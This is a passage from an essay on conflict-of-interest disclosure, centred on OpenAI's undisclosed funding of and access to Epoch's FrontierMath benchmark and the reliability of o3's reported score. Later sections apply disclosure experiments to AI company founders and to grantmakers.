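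Epoch announced the benchmark on 7 November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. It had asked OpenAI for permission to mention the company, but received it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model. About seven hours before that presentation, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". OpenAI then announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, as The Decoder reports. Neither Epoch in that line nor OpenAI in its presentation disclosed that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers.

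That became public in January 2025, after the contractor complained on LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply and said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the funder or its access. Epoch later stated that the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both accounts can be true if Epoch could mention a sponsor but not name OpenAI, but then the contract does not explain why many contributors heard nothing about a sponsor.

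The secrecy mattered to contributors even if o3's score was fair. Some would have refused to help an AI company improve its models. The contractor also pointed out that people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit than from OpenAI, so hiding the sponsor may have made the problems cheaper.

### Was the o3 score reliable?

OpenAI had promised Epoch not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. An OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, said the company had not used them to guide o3's development. Epoch's lead mathematician believed o3's score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. The critic Gary Marcus told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's public presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful".

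Access can inflate a score even if a company keeps a promise not to train on the problems. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model on 300 problems, and each version would solve 20% of them on average. By luck alone, the best version will probably score about 24%. If the company releases that version and reports its score, the score will overstate the model's ability by about four percentage points. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and such luck could not explain a rise from 2% to 25%.

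The 50 problems with secret solutions offered a better check than a promise. A model that can solve 25% of such problems would usually solve between 7 and 18 of the 50, while one that can solve 2% would solve about one. The test could therefore expose a large exaggeration but not a small one. OpenAI would also receive the questions and could, in principle, pay mathematicians to solve them. The set was not ready when OpenAI announced the o3 result. Besiroglu described it in his apology as if it already existed, but Epoch later said it was still being completed.

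### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to publish that information. It also began contacting the existing contributors individually. It continued its relationship with OpenAI, which had already commissioned another set of even harder problems.

These promises would improve Epoch's conduct, because a mathematician who knows the sponsor in advance can refuse to take part. Epoch made them after public criticism, which suggests that exposure had some effect. The secret solutions are weaker evidence of this, since Epoch had planned them before the complaint.

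The disclosure also reduced trust in Epoch, and some of that loss was deserved. But readers could learn little from the funder's name about whether the 25.2% figure was right. To judge that, they needed to know who had seen the answers and what an independent test had found. The doctors in Kesselheim's experiment at least had a description of each trial's methods, whereas readers in December 2024 had only a one-line acknowledgement.

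### How far the results apply to founders and donors

A founder who already owns a large stake resembles the advisers who could not avoid their conflict. But founders speak to many people at once, and journalists, rivals and courts can challenge what they say, so the coin-jar experiment probably overstates how much disclosure would worsen their behaviour. Cain and Banker (2020) warn in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that experiments can also overstate the benefits of disclosure, because it works best in those that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. It is harder to discount the claims of a founder who sincerely believes that the company's product is safe. The public may also wait years to learn whether the founder was right, so concern for reputation may do little to restrain what the founder says.

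Disclosure is more likely to change conduct if people know about it before they accept a stake. If OpenAI had told Brockman that it would publish the size of his holding, he might have asked for less, or directors might have offered less. The experiments make this plausible, but participants gave up only a few dollars to avoid a conflict of interest. The payments to doctors suggest that people are much less willing to give up large sums, and a founder's stake can be very large.

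The experiments also guaranteed that advisers who claimed to have no conflict were telling the truth. Altman told the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI but did not mention his interest through Y Combinator. A partial statement like that can win the same trust that participants gave to advisers who had no conflict.

None of these experiments asked anyone to give money to a charity, so they provide little evidence on whether openness increases donations. They are more useful for understanding how a donor might judge a recommendation. In 2017, Open Philanthropy disclosed its ties to OpenAI but not whether its advisers who worked at OpenAI had helped to assess the grant. Much like the estimators, readers had a reason for doubt but no way to tell how much was warranted. An independent assessment of the grant would have helped them more than further details about the relationships.

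The dice-game results are more relevant inside a grantmaker. An employee who must tell a colleague or boss that the organisation of that person's friend should not receive a grant is under similar social pressure, usually with much more at stake than a voucher. Coefficient's policy lets lawyers require an independent reviewer, which should help if the reviewer does not have to face the person with the conflict. It would help further if the grantmaker did not tell that person what the reviewer recommended.
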